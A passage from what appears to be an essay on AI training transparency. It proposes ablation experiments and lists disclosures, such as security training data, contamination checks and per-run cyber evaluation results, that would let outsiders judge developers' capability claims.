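When training stages are merged, researchers can't remove one, but they can still change the mixture of tasks by leaving out one kind, replacing it with neutral tasks and training again. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests merged training by comparing training in separate stages with a unified form that mixes the same 796,175 worked examples into the initial training or the reinforcement learning. Researchers could label tasks that fit several categories by their content and vary the share of each label.

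Such experiments can show what happens when a developer leaves out one ingredient, though they won't determine how much each contributed when the ingredients strengthen each other. The effect of leaving one out is more useful to anyone deciding what to train on.

### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can't run most of the training experiments on frontier models, but they could judge developers' claims much better with the following information:

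- The amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, tool use and security, in computation or training steps.
- All security material in training, classified by content. Defensive exercises and repairs of security flaws should count even if the developer's purpose was to teach programming.
- The same information about any model whose outputs the new model learned from.
- The date when the data for each training stage ends.
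- A check for overlap between training and test tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one that compares all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning.
- The scaffold, tools and internet access in each test, and whether the model trained in that scaffold.
- Scores at several budgets for both the new model and its predecessor under the same conditions. Tu and colleagues ask for such curves with at least three repetitions.
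- The result of every run on every task, with refusals and technical faults marked separately from failures.
- Cyber scores of intermediate checkpoints, and of any version trained without one of the ingredients.

Developers may regard some of this as a trade secret, but they could publish rough ranges and let an independent auditor check the exact figures. Test conditions and individual run results reveal much less about how a company trains its models, so there is less reason to withhold them.
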